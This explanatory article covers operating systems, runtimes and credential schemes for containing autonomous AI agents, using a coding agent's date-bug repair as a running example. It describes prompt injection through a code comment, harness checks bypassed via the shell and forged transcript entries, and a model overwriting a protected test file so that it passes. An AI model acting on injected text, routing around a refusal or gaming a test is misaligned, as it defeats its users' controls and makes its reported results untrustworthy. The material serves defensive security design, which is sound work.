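# Agentic computing: operating systems and data centres built for autonomous AI agents, and the safety of running them

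## What agentic computing is and what it changes for an operating system

Agentic computing is the design of operating systems, clusters and data-centre hardware for work that AI agents, as well as people, start and steer. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses an action, has software carry it out, and reads the result before choosing the next. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. A developer describes a fault or a new feature, and the agent edits files and runs commands until it has a change to propose. Agents run under accounts, file permissions and process controls that were designed decades ago for people and conventional software. People in the field disagree about how much of this has to change for agents, and at which layer.

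### Once round the loop

Suppose a developer keeps an invoicing program in a repository, a folder that holds the source code and the history of changes to it. A test, which is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the answer, has begun to fail. Adding a month to 31 January should give the last day of February, but the code gives 3 March. The developer opens a coding agent on a laptop and asks it to fix the failing test.

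This agent consists of a language model, usually on a server elsewhere, and an ordinary program on the laptop, often called a harness. The harness sends the model the developer's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools with descriptions. The model returns text that includes a tool call. This is a request, in a fixed format the harness recognises, for software outside the model to do something, in this case run the test. The harness runs the test, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back. The model now has the error message and returns another tool call, perhaps to read the file with the date code. A small repair may take a dozen turns of this loop or several dozen, and the loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

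The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions on the laptop, such as changing files, using whatever access the harness has.

Some tools come with the harness. Others connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. MCP is an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools and data sources. For example, the maker of a bug tracker can write one MCP connector, and any agent that supports the protocol can then look up bugs.

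To finish the repair, the agent must read the repository, run code, download the packages (libraries by other programmers) that the invoicing program depends on, and propose a change for a colleague to review. An outside contributor who once improved the date code left a comment beside it, a few lines of English that the model will read along with the rest of the file.

### What the operating system supplies

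The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system that controls the hardware and enforces the rules on every program. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes ordinarily cannot read. When the harness runs the test, the kernel creates a process for it. To read the disk or open a network connection, that process has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to perform the operation. The kernel checks the request against its rules before acting.

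Most of those rules refer to user accounts. An account identifies a person, or sometimes a service, that uses the machine. A new process normally inherits the account of the process that started it. The developer started the harness and the harness started the test, so both run under the developer's account, and the kernel applies the developer's permissions to them.

Operators who want more separation than accounts provide commonly use containers or virtual machines. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and hardware support keeps it separate from others on the same machine. A cluster is a group of machines that scheduling software manages as one pool, picking a machine for each job a user submits. A laptop can handle one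 repair, but a company that wanted 10,000 such repairs at once would need a cluster.

An agent reproduces a surprising amount of this structure one level up. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares the tool call to the system-call boundary, because the tool call is the fixed interface through which the model's output reaches files, programs and the network. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) draws the comparison in more detail, matching the way OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts sub-agents with fork, the Unix system call by which one process creates another, and an agent's request for approval with sudo, the command that gives a Unix user administrator powers for a particular task.

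### The assumption that agents break

On a conventional desktop or server, code fixes what a program does, and the program may use all the access of the person who started it. Such broad access is tolerable because the program's behaviour is fixed. A text editor could delete every document its user owns, but people don't worry much about this because its developers did not write it to do that, and an inspection of the code (or a signature from a reputable developer) gives evidence of how it will behave on every later run.

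That inspection is far less useful with an agent. The same harness, with the same model and the same request, may issue quite different commands in two repositories because their files contain different text. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* reports this argument from IronClaw, an agent system built around operating-system-style protection: traditional software security assumes deterministic code, but an attacker can redirect an agent through ordinary language without exploiting a bug in the code.

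The assumption was never quite true. A command shell runs whatever text it receives, and a web browser runs code from every site it opens. But the shell's text normally comes from a person or from a script that somebody chose to run. An agent's next command comes from the model's output, and everything the model has read can influence that output, including the stranger's comment. The browser is the closer precedent, and it supports the case for change, because browser makers confined each site's code instead of continuing to trust it with the user's full access.

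*Ring-0 by Default* takes its title from a processor's most privileged mode, in which the kernel runs. The standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot reliably tell them apart, and the harness then acts on the model's output with the user's full authority. Approval prompts and sandboxes (enclosed environments that limit what the code in them can reach) restrict the agent's actions at its boundary, but they create no second privilege level inside it. The title seems right as a description of the inside of the agent, where nothing corresponds to the line between kernel and program. Read literally, it overstates the case, because the laptop's kernel still denies the agent anything it would deny the user.

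Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, list further mismatches. An agent may stay active for days or weeks and keep its identity while its underlying processes restart or move to another machine. A scheduler that divides up processor time treats a waiting agent as idle, although the agent may be awaiting a person's approval or nearing its spending limit. Ordinary monitoring records processor and memory use, but an operator investigating an accident needs to know what the agent had read, which action it proposed and which rule allowed it. These arguments rest on architecture, not measurement, and how much they matter depends on the job. A ten-minute repair hardly strains the notion of a process, though the mismatch over authority is present from the first command.

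Their remedy is to treat the model's output as a proposal, which conventional, predictable software then allows or refuses. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took much the same position at the company's Ignite conference in November 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Copilot integra Word, Excel e PowerPoint e lancia Autopilot*, he conceded that nobody can simply trust such models, because people have not yet managed to align them or understand their inner workings. He proposed separating the intelligence a model supplies from the authority an organisation grants it. TecnoAndroid added that Microsoft's safeguards have yet to be proven in practice.

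### Least privilege and ambient authority

That separation follows the principle of least privilege, one of the design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work with only the access the job requires, which limits the damage an error or attack can do. The paper's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. On the laptop, the developer is the principal and the agent is not, so the system has no separate place to record what the agent may do, and the agent's actions appear under the developer's name.

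This obstacle was later named ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for people who are allowed through. Unix files work like this. A program names the file it wants without presenting a credential, and the account it runs under determines whether the request succeeds. In discussions of agents, the term usually has the slightly broader meaning used here, which is access that a program has merely because of the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it.

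This does harm even if the account's owner is honest. Miller and colleagues retell a standard story about a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler got its authority from one party and the file name from another, and nothing in the request tied the two together. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. A coding agent that reads the stranger's comment while holding the developer's access is in a similar position.

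Miller and colleagues also explain why accounts are poorly suited to enforcing least privilege. Access lists are easiest to maintain when their entries seldom change, so administrators list people, and all of a person's programs share one entry. Phones moved away from this some time ago. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that Android and iOS apps declare the permissions they want, and the user has to grant them before the app can reach certain data or features. However, coding agents mostly run on desktops and servers, which still use the older arrangement.

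For the date repair, the gap between need and reach looks roughly like this.

| Step in the repair | What the step needs | What an ordinary account typically adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Read access to one folder | The rest of the home directory, including other projects and private documents |
| Run the test | A few processes and some temporary files | Any program the developer can start, background jobs that outlast the agent, and the settings files that run at each login |
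| Download packages | A connection to one package registry | Any internet address, and often the company's internal network |
| Propose a change | Permission to add one proposal to one repository | Keys that log in to other machines, cloud credentials and the browser profile |

The security vendor grith gives a similar list in *Zero Ambient Authority*, for an agent that only has to tidy up one function. Grith has a product to sell, but a developer can check most of the list in a few minutes. Details vary between systems, since some ask before a program opens certain folders, and browsers often encrypt saved passwords. The download step is a particular concern because many packages run their own code during installation, under the same account.

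Suppose the stranger writes in the comment that anyone working on the date code should first run a certain setup script. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, a failure called prompt injection, the script runs with everything listed in the right-hand column.

Giving an agent only the permissions in the middle column requires somebody to know them in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an attack that a token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented. But the same user's next task, fixing a failing build, required permission to write, and the one after that might have required a second repository. According to the paper, an agent's authority is usually fixed when it is issued, and the part of the agent that plans cannot see it. If users have to approve each extension instead, they are likely to approve broad ones to keep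 the work going. Least privilege is therefore harder to achieve for an agent than for a text editor, even with perfect enforcement.

### What people mean by an "agentic operating system"

The word "agentic" became common only in 2024, partly through the AI researcher Andrew Ng, and software companies soon attached it to "operating system". Companies and researchers use "agentic operating system" to mean at least three different things, only some of which would change what the coding agent can access on the laptop.

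For Microsoft it has meant features inside Windows. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025: Windows at the frontier of work* (2025) describes making agents "part of the OS experience" and embedding their capabilities in core Windows services. VentureBeat reported that executives were calling Windows the first "agentic OS". The new features included a registry through which agents find MCP connectors, and an agent workspace, a separate desktop session in which an agent works under its own account with minimal access by default. These features were in preview in November 2025, and the workspace preview was private. If the date repair ran in such a session, the kernel could check the agent's own account instead of the developer's.

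Researchers tend to use "agent operating system" to mean a management layer above an unmodified kernel. Sharma and Shah define it as a software layer that manages the lifecycle, execution, coordination and governance of agents, with deterministic enforcement. Their reference design needs no kernel modifications and uses the existing system for isolation. *AgenticOS* (2026), a research design, would make each agent declare its task before it starts and would grant only the capabilities that the task requires. A management layer protects the developer's keys only if every agent action must pass through it. A test process that can make its own system calls under the developer's account bypasses it.

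The third meaning refers to workplace software. Slack's *What Is an Agentic OS?* (2026) describes an "operating layer for AI" that coordinates agents and connects them to a company's data and apps, and contrasts it with traditional operating systems, which manage hardware and run applications. At Ignite 2026, Nadella similarly called the assistant Copilot "the new operating system for work" and described apps as plugins to it. ITPro's *Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* traces the idea to the plans that Salesforce, Slack's owner, presented for Slack in 2025. Such software can keep an agent out of a mailbox or a channel, but it doesn't control whether the kernel gives a process on the laptop access to a file.

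Most of the promotion comes from companies with something to sell, and Microsoft's pitch has changed over time. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, Microsoft had earlier tried to sell "Copilot+" PCs on the strength of Recall, a searchable record of the user's screen, but this stalled after experts warned of a security risk. By June 2026 Microsoft was promoting Windows as the best platform for building agents. Some of the research also has industry ties, since Sharma and Shah did their work within the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares data-centre designs.

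Companies now use the same language about data centres. NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026) reports that Nadella, in his announcements of 17 November 2026, wrote that Microsoft is redesigning the basic computing, storage and networking services of Azure, its cloud, to work "at agent scale". Hardware makers extend the idea to processors designed with agents in mind. The concern here is capacity more than permission, specifically the load that 10,000 simultaneous repairs would put on the machines when each spends part of its time waiting for a model and part running tests.

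## Choosing where the agent layer sits

When the coding agent's model returns a tool call, some software has to decide whether the command runs. That software can be part of the agent application, a separate runtime between the agent and the kernel, part of the operating system, or a service that runs the whole agent on a remote machine. Designers disagree about where to put it, partly because the places with the most information about what an agent is doing also tend to be the easiest to bypass.

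In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor, computer security's standard for software of this sort. *Ring-0 by Default* judges agents by his criteria: nothing can bypass the monitor, the programs it controls cannot tamper with it, and an outsider can verify that it works. Rules in the agent's standing instructions meet none of these criteria, since they only influence what the model outputs.

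| Where the layer sits | What it can enforce | What information reaches it | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent application | Checks on the application's own tools | The request, the conversation and every tool call | A shell command that does what another tool refused, or any hostile code in the same process |
| In a runtime above the kernel | Rules, queues and budgets for agents that have no other route to models, tools and storage | Tool calls from many agents, with the task attached | A process that makes its own system calls or has its own credentials |
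| In the operating system | Limits on files, processes and connections, including those of child processes | System calls and accounts, but not the reason for an action unless a higher layer supplies it | A flaw in the kernel, or a harmful action that the rules permit |
| On a remote machine | Separation from the user's own computer | Everything that happens on the remote machine | Credentials and connections that the user passes to it |

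### Checks inside the application

The harness is the natural first place for checks. It has the developer's request, the text the model has received and the exact parameters of every tool call, so it can show the developer a sensible prompt, such as whether to let the agent install a new package. It also works on any operating system without administrator rights.

*Ring-0 by Default* tested how well such checks hold in thirteen experiments on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The access checks applied to individual tools, not to the whole process, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the shell. Suppose the developer has configured the harness to protect the file that contains the failing test. The file tool will refuse to edit it, but the model can return a shell command that overwrites the file so that the test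 passes. This can happen without an attacker if the model tries another way after a refusal.

All three products also loaded a forged entry in a saved transcript as though the user had typed it. The experiments tested whether each boundary held and did not measure how often real attacks would succeed. All three products also offer a sandbox, which can confine the shell only because something outside the harness enforces it.

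Adding a policy library to the application doesn't remove the problem. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, evaluates written policies before each tool call. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes its documentation, which describes "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". The library and the agent share a process, so code that gains control of that process can change the policy or skip the check. Such a library seems well suited to catching a model's mistakes, which arrive as ordinary tool calls, but it is much weaker against a malicious package that the agent has loaded into the same process.

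### AIOS and the runtime above the kernel

Most later work on agent operating systems refers back to *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a design from Rutgers University motivated by a capacity problem. Agents that shared a model sent it their prompts directly. If a prompt did not fit in the graphics processor's memory, the request failed and the agent tried again. Nothing prevented one agent from flooding the model while the others waited.

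The AIOS kernel is a layer between the agents and everything they share. Despite its name, it runs above the conventional kernel. A development kit turns an agent's requests into AIOS calls. `llm_generate` requests model output, `mem_read` retrieves part of the agent's history, `sto_write` stores data and `tool_run` runs a tool. In the date repair, the agent would use `llm_generate` to get the model's next step, `tool_run` to run the test, and `llm_generate` again to have the model read the error.

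A scheduler puts each call in a queue for the module that handles it. It can serve calls in order of arrival or rotate among them, giving each a slice of time. Rotation requires interrupting a model mid-answer, which the context manager handles. If the model's supplier exposes only text, the context manager saves the text so far. If the model exposes more of its workings, the context manager can also save the state of the search through possible continuations, and the model later resumes from that point.

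The memory manager gives each agent a fixed block of memory for its conversation history and tool results. Once the block is 80% full (the default threshold), the manager moves the less-used items to disk through a separate storage manager. The tool manager loads tools, checks their parameters and counts how many copies of each are running. If a tool has reached its limit, the manager skips to a request it can serve. An access manager assigns agents to privilege groups, which determine whose data they can read, and asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletion.

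Mei and colleagues reported that agents running on AIOS achieved up to 2.1 times the throughput of the same agents without it. In one experiment, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a standard set of short programming problems, the total running time fell from 152.1 minutes to 74.2 when the scheduler served calls in order of arrival, and to 77.3 when it rotated among them. The average wait fell from 9.8 minutes to about 3. Rotation took slightly longer overall because of the switching, but it shortened the longest waits, with 90% of waits under 4.2 minutes, compared with 5.0 for order of arrival.

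The test conditions favoured a scheduler. Up to 250 agents competed for one 24-gigabyte graphics processor, and the model handled one prompt at a time. Mei and colleagues attribute the gain to AIOS not trying to load prompts that would not fit in memory. The experiment compared AIOS with no scheduling, and a model server with an ordinary queue would probably save much of the same time without an agent operating system.

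The agents also solved slightly more problems with AIOS, but this is weak evidence. On SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of 300 real repository faults much like the date bug, one type of agent solved 3.9% without AIOS and 4.3% with it, a difference of about one repair. Mei and colleagues attribute the coding improvements to better-structured prompts, which a developer could add to any harness.

### A system call that agents can skip

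The comparison with an operating system is weaker for protection. A real system call passes control to a kernel whose memory the calling process cannot read or change. According to Zou and colleagues, AIOS runs as a web server, and the agents that users submit to it run as threads inside the server's process. Threads in a process share memory, so an agent's code can reach the storage manager without making an AIOS call. The separation between agent and kernel therefore holds only if agents follow the convention of using AIOS calls.

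Other agents connect to AIOS over the network. They can't access the server's memory, but Zou and colleagues found that the server does not require them to authenticate. The researchers also describe its permission manager as a stub.

None of this affects the speed-up, because the agents in that experiment had no reason to cheat. But Mei and colleagues also claimed that the separation improves safety, and that claim fails for an agent that may end up running hostile code. Zou and colleagues are promoting a rival design, and they rated other systems from their own reading of documentation and source code as of May 2026. But the point about threads is easy to check, since AIOS is open source.

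A runtime can do better than this. OpenFang, an open-source runtime that Zou and colleagues also examined, applies quota checks and permission filters to every message sent to an agent it hosts, and logs the message. But an agent that runs elsewhere and only exchanges messages with OpenFang makes its model and tool calls outside those checks.

### Designs for a control layer that agents cannot avoid

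Most 2026 designs try to make the runtime mandatory. In their first paper, Sharma and Shah place a fixed sequence of steps between the model's proposal and the action. The control layer checks the tool call's parameters against a declared format, applies policy, risk and budget rules, runs the tool in a sandbox, examines the output and writes a log entry. It refuses if the rules are ambiguous. It also allots model time and tool time separately.

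Sharma and Shah's second paper, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), moves from one machine to many. It divides the layer into a governance part, which determines what an agent may do and on whose authority, and a runtime part, which coordinates the approved work. A program requests a named capability, such as summarising a case, without naming a model or vendor. The layer discards providers that break hard rules, such as limits on where data may be processed, and ranks the rest by cost, speed and reliability. Low-level enforcement uses existing Linux features such as seccomp, which filters a process's system calls, and cgroups, which cap its use of resources.

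The second paper is a draft, version 0.8, and reports no benchmark results. An implementation called aos-core, which is still changing, covers some parts of the architecture. The two papers are useful as a checklist of what a control layer should do, but they contain little evidence that such a layer works.

AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, goes further towards closing the bypass. It gives an agent three entrances, one each to models, tools and storage, and removes every other route. A local trusted service stands behind the entrances and keeps the agent's cryptographic keys, so the agent's own code never handles them. Permissions come from several parties, and the service uses only those that all of them grant:

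$$S_{\text{eff}} = S_{\text{dev}} \cap S_{\text{ops}} \cap S_{\text{ctx}}$$

Here $S_{\text{dev}}$ is what the agent's developer declared, $S_{\text{ops}}$ is what the operator granted, and $S_{\text{ctx}}$ is what the current context allows. If the developer declares access to all files but the operator allows only the invoicing repository, the agent can access only that repository.

Before each tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and loads that list into Linux through eBPF, a feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. The limits cover every process the tool starts, so the test could not evade them by launching a second program. This design combines two of the places in the table. The runtime, which has information about the task, sets the limits, and the kernel enforces them.

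However, Zou and colleagues have not yet measured AgentKernel's speed or tested it against attackers, and its central guarantee has a weak point. They say operators could deploy it as a separate service or as a library embedded in the application, provided the agent has no other route to its resources. But an embedded library shares memory with the agent, which is their own objection to AIOS. The kernel's file and network limits would still hold in that arrangement, but it is hard to see how the checks on models and memory would. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that existing credentials or direct file access would break the guarantee, and that operators with mixed systems will struggle to rule these out. The trusted part is also large and includes language-model classifiers whose resistance to attack nobody has established.

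### Moving the boundary into the operating system

A kernel is much harder to bypass than a runtime, but it receives far less information about the task. Zou and colleagues point out that a prompt injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no system-call rule. The kernel can record that the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, but it cannot detect that the contents came from a stranger's comment. Zou and colleagues compare this with a network firewall that filters packets but lets through a malicious database query.

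*AgenticOS*, whose authors mostly work at Tencent, responds by changing what agents can ask for. A minimal trusted kernel at the bottom only allocates memory, schedules processor time and certifies what is running. Agents cannot call the kernel. They run in sealed environments called capsules and send structured requests to a policy layer, which compares each request with the agent's declared task. A gateway then carries out approved requests to the outside world and holds the passwords and keys itself.

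The usual calls to open a file, create a process or open a network connection do not exist inside a capsule. Instead, an agent calls named operations such as `ReadDeclaredDoc`, `FetchJSON`, `RunUnitTest` and `ApplyPatch`. A build tool generates each agent's list of operations from its declaration, and undeclared operations have no entry point. For the date repair, the declaration would cover reading the repository, running the tests and applying a patch. If the model then followed the stranger's comment and tried to run a setup script, it would have no operation for doing so.

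This is an attractive answer to prompt injection, but the date repair exposes a gap. A unit test is a program, so an agent that can apply any patch and then run the tests can execute any code by putting it in a test. *AgenticOS* prohibits combinations of operations that allow arbitrary execution, but this pair allows it, at least on the machine that runs the tests. The paper discusses dangerous combinations, though its main example is data leaking through a chain of permitted steps. An operator would still need to run the tests in a conventional sandbox.

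*AgenticOS* presents no prototype or measurements. Its design would also be hard to adopt, because existing software would need to be modified to run in a capsule, and each request passes through several layers, so it has more overhead than an ordinary system call. The paper suggests moving one delegable task at a time to the new system.

Phones already have a modest version of the same idea. Apple's App Intents, introduced in 2022, and Google's AppFunctions, which arrived with Android 16 in 2025, let developers declare which of an app's functions other software can call through the operating system. On Android, the caller needs a special permission. An invoicing app could offer a function that creates an invoice but none that exports the customer list, and an assistant using this interface would never touch the app's database. This protection doesn't apply to an agent that reads the screen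 and presses buttons for the user, because it doesn't need declared functions.

### Sending the agent to another machine

The last option is to keep the agent's work off the developer's computer entirely. Services such as E2B provide isolated cloud environments for running AI-generated code. For the date repair, the environment would contain a fresh copy of the repository, a connection to the package registry and a token that can propose one change. If the stranger's setup script ran there, it would find no browser profile and no keys to other machines, and the operator could delete the environment afterwards.

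A developer can undo much of this separation by copying a full set of cloud credentials into the environment or connecting it to the company's internal network. Either one restores much of the access that made the laptop dangerous. Zou and colleagues add that sandboxes separate inside from outside but do little about what an agent reads or remembers, so a misleading comment can still lead to a bad patch. Remote machines also reduce confidentiality, because the source code leaves the laptop and the user has to trust the cloud provider. This hardly matters for a public code library, but it may be the deciding factor for private messages or medical records.

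### Whether agents belong in the operating system

Identity is a good argument for new system abstractions. A kernel identifies a process by a number and an account, and neither changes when the process begins to do something different. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) observes that an agent's function changes with the tools and skills it connects to, and its behaviour may change with the model behind it. A rule for "the coding agent" may therefore refer to something different from one day to the next. The paper proposes that an agent's identity include its goal, model and skills as well as its account.

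Kubernetes, the widely used software for managing containers across a cluster, is a precedent for adding a layer of this kind. It groups containers into units called pods, each with its own network address and restart rules, while Linux still runs the processes underneath. Sharma and Shah see agents as the next reason to add a layer, since one task may now cross several agents, companies and machines, and no single kernel records who authorised the final step.

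A strong opposing view is that an agent is an untrusted program, and operating systems have had ways to contain untrusted programs for years. A sandbox can contain an agent without any knowledge of its purpose, and it works equally well whether the model has made a mistake, followed an injected instruction or loaded a malicious package. Existing tools can restrict a program's access to files and the network on Linux and macOS without a container. Even the proposals for new abstractions rely on existing isolation mechanisms. *Towards an Agent Operating System*, for example, defines an agent as a container or pod plus a model session, credentials and memory.

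For a single date repair, the second view seems mostly right. A sandbox limited to one folder, one package registry and one narrow token would remove nearly all the excess access in the earlier table. It would not prevent a bad change to the date code, but neither would most of the new designs, and a colleague reviews the change anyway. The case for new abstractions gets stronger as agents share memory or hand each other work. *Ring-0 by Default* lists five problems for which it finds no operating-system defence to copy. A stronger sandbox around the whole agent does not fix two of them: the agent writes its own audit log, and it trusts whatever saved state it loads when it resumes.

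A third group objects to the access itself. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, gave the example at the South by Southwest conference in March 2025 of an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends. Such an agent needs access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. She argued that this amounts to something like administrator access across all of them, and that the data would very likely go to a cloud server for processing.

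Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, so the servers in between can't read it. But an agent with access to the recipient's screen or files can read the message after decryption, and better encryption cannot prevent that. The sender, who may have chosen Signal for its privacy, has no say in whether the recipient runs an agent. In December 2025 Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, who leads Signal's policy work, presented this argument at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany. They wanted platforms to keep agents out of an app unless its developer opts in.

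In May 2025, Signal's Windows app began marking its window as protected content, a technique video services use to prevent copying, so that Recall's screenshots of it came out blank. Signal admitted that this could interfere with accessibility tools such as screen readers, but complained that Windows gave developers no better way to block Recall.

By then Microsoft had redesigned Recall so that it stays off until the user turns it on, encrypts its record and keeps it on the computer, and lets the user exclude apps. The agent workspace Microsoft previewed later in 2025 also limits what agents can access. These measures address theft and the user's consent, but they don't give the app's developer a say, as Signal had asked. Apple's and Google's declared functions come closer because the developer chooses what to expose, although an agent that reads the screen would bypass that choice.

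Signal's objection is better understood as a case against giving agents broad access, wherever the controls on them sit, than as a case against putting those controls in the operating system. A desktop app cannot reliably block an agent that runs under the user's account, so Signal depends on the operating system to keep agents out of its messages.

### Where to run the date repair

The developer with one failing test does not need an agent operating system in any of these senses. The harness's own prompts are worth keeping because the harness has the context to make them useful, but the operating system should limit which files and connections the shell, the test and the package installers can use. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) are one recent mechanism for this on Windows. A developer who has valuable credentials on the laptop, or whose repository has many contributions from strangers,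 has good reason to use a remote machine instead.

The company with 10,000 repairs needs a runtime to queue requests to the model, cap spending and record which repair belongs to which repository. AIOS provides some evidence that scheduling helps when the model is the bottleneck. Each repair would run in its own environment on a remote machine, whose kernel would enforce the environment's limits. The company should keep the runtime, and any credentials broader than a single repair needs, outside those environments. If the runtime shares a process with the code that runs the tests, one malicious package could reach the controls for all 10,000 repairs.

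## Giving an agent its own identity and a limited share of authority

An operating system can apply stricter rules to an agent than to the agent's user only if it can tell them apart. On the developer's laptop it usually can't, because both use the developer's account. If an administrator bars the account from a folder of customer records to keep the agent out, the developer loses access too.

Systems outside the laptop have even less information about whether the agent or the developer acted. The laptop's kernel tracks which process started which, so an investigator with good process records could trace a deleted file back to the harness. But the repository host, the service that stores the company's code, receives only a credential, a piece of data that proves who is making a request or what they may do. If the agent presents the developer's credential, the host logs the request as the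 developer's.

Suppose the company later finds a change under the developer's name that disabled a check on large refunds. The agent may have made it without the developer's knowledge, or a dishonest developer may have made it by hand and blamed the agent. The company lacks non-repudiation, the security term for evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, warns that agents undermine non-repudiation when they run commands with a user's authorisation.

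Attackers benefit from the same confusion. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments and alter contracts while looking legitimate in the audit logs. To shut out such an agent, the company also has to cancel credentials that the developer needs for other work.

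### Tags, local accounts and directory identities on Windows

The mildest remedy leaves the agent in the user's account and labels its processes. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes coding agents that run in the user's session, where Windows can tag the processes they start so that administrators can attribute the activity. Microsoft probably chose this arrangement for coding agents because the developer's tools and settings keep working.

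However, a tag doesn't restrict access, so any limits have to come from separate file and network rules. A tag on a laptop process also has no effect at the repository host unless the agent's credential carries the same information. In late November 2026, Microsoft's page still said that Entra, the company's directory service, "will help" distinguish agent actions from human ones.

A separate local account, as in the agent workspace, is a stronger measure because the kernel can treat the agent and the user differently. Microsoft announced such accounts in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) for Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that operates apps by clicking and typing. The agent gets a standard account without administrator rights, and the user shares files with it much as they would with a family member on the same computer. The feature was off by default.

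The early defaults were fairly broad. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), turning the setting on gave agents read and write access to six folders when they needed it, including Documents, Desktop and Downloads. Later preview builds asked for consent and let users set access for each agent. Agent accounts could also open any folder available to all authenticated users and run any app installed for everyone. An agent working on a repository inside Documents might therefore also have access to tax returns the developer kept there, though not automatically to login keys stored elsewhere in the home directory.

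Microsoft's stated principles go further than these controls. Under them, an agent must never have more access than the user who started it, and its privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". The file settings offered three choices (always allow, ask every time, never allow), none of which sets a time limit. On some company machines, management profiles for the agent accounts also remained after the assistant had closed.

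A local account also works only on the laptop. To propose its change, the agent needs a credential that the repository host recognises. If the developer pastes in a personal access key, the agent acts on the host under the developer's identity instead of its own.

An identity from the organisation's directory can solve that problem. The directory is the central record of who belongs to the organisation and what they may use, and the organisation's other services already check it. Administrators can give an agent its own entry, apply policies to it on many machines and disable it without affecting the developer's entry.

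Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes a version of this that is part of an early preview of MXC. An agent can run in a separate Windows session under a distinct account. Windows gives the session a local or Entra-backed identity and attributes everything in the session to that identity. Microsoft says that on pooled machines the identity is tied to the session instead of the device, so an agent's actions can be traced to the agent even if it uses a different machine each time.

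The coding agent may not get any of this by default. In its June post, Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is quicker and keeps them in the user's environment, and GitHub adopted it for its command-line agent. A developer who wants the date repair to run under its own identity would have to choose session isolation. At first this supported only sessions without a desktop, which should be enough for an agent that edits files and runs tests.

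Even a good directory identity only establishes which agent is acting. An administrator can still give that agent far too much authority, such as access to every repository for a year.

### Delegating one permission

The remaining option is a short-lived credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for. It can be combined with any of the arrangements above, because the local account limits what the agent can do on the laptop, while the credential limits what it can do on services elsewhere.

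Most systems of this sort build on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may use part of somebody's account. OAuth gives the app a token, a credential that stands for a limited permission, so the user doesn't have to share a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) extended the standard so that a program can trade one token for another. The trade can result in impersonation, where the new token identifies only the user and the service cannot tell that anyone else is involved. It can also result in delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token records that it is acting for the user.

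For the date repair, delegation could work as follows:

1. The developer signs in, and the company's authorisation server, which issues tokens, gives the harness a token that represents the developer. This is the subject token. It can include a `may_act` entry naming the coding agent as someone allowed to act for the developer.
2. The agent obtains a credential of its own, the actor token. A company could issue it with SPIFFE, an existing framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.
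3. The harness sends both to the authorisation server. It names the service where it will use the new token (the audience) and the permission it wants (the scope), here the repository host and permission to propose a change to the invoicing code.
4. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues a new token with that audience and scope and an expiry time, perhaps thirty minutes away.
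5. The agent presents the new token to the repository host, which can log that the coding agent proposed a change on the developer's behalf.

If the harness leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation, not delegation. Even if the harness includes it, the server may issue a token that doesn't name the agent, so an operator should inspect one that the server has issued.

When a program asks for several permissions at several services in one request, the request covers every combination. For example, an agent may need to write to the repository host and read from the package registry. If it requests `read` and `write` at both together, it is also asking to write to the registry, which could let it publish a malicious package under the company's name. The agent can avoid this by making a separate request for each service, limited to the permission it needs there.

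### When the agent starts another agent

The coding agent may start a search agent to find every place in the invoicing program that uses the faulty date function. The search agent needs to read the repository but has no reason to propose changes. A suitable token for it would contain something like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "developer@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent-04",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-17" }
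  },
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "scope": "invoicing:read",
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

The `sub` at the top is the developer the agents are working for. The outer `act` names the agent now acting, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. The last line is the expiry time, 10:10 on 1 December 2026, written in seconds since 1970.

Authority should shrink, or at least never grow, at each step. If $S_n$ is the set of permissions in the $n$th token and $t_n$ is its expiry time, the authorisation server should ensure that

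$$S_{n+1} \subseteq S_n \quad \text{and} \quad t_{n+1} \le t_n.$$

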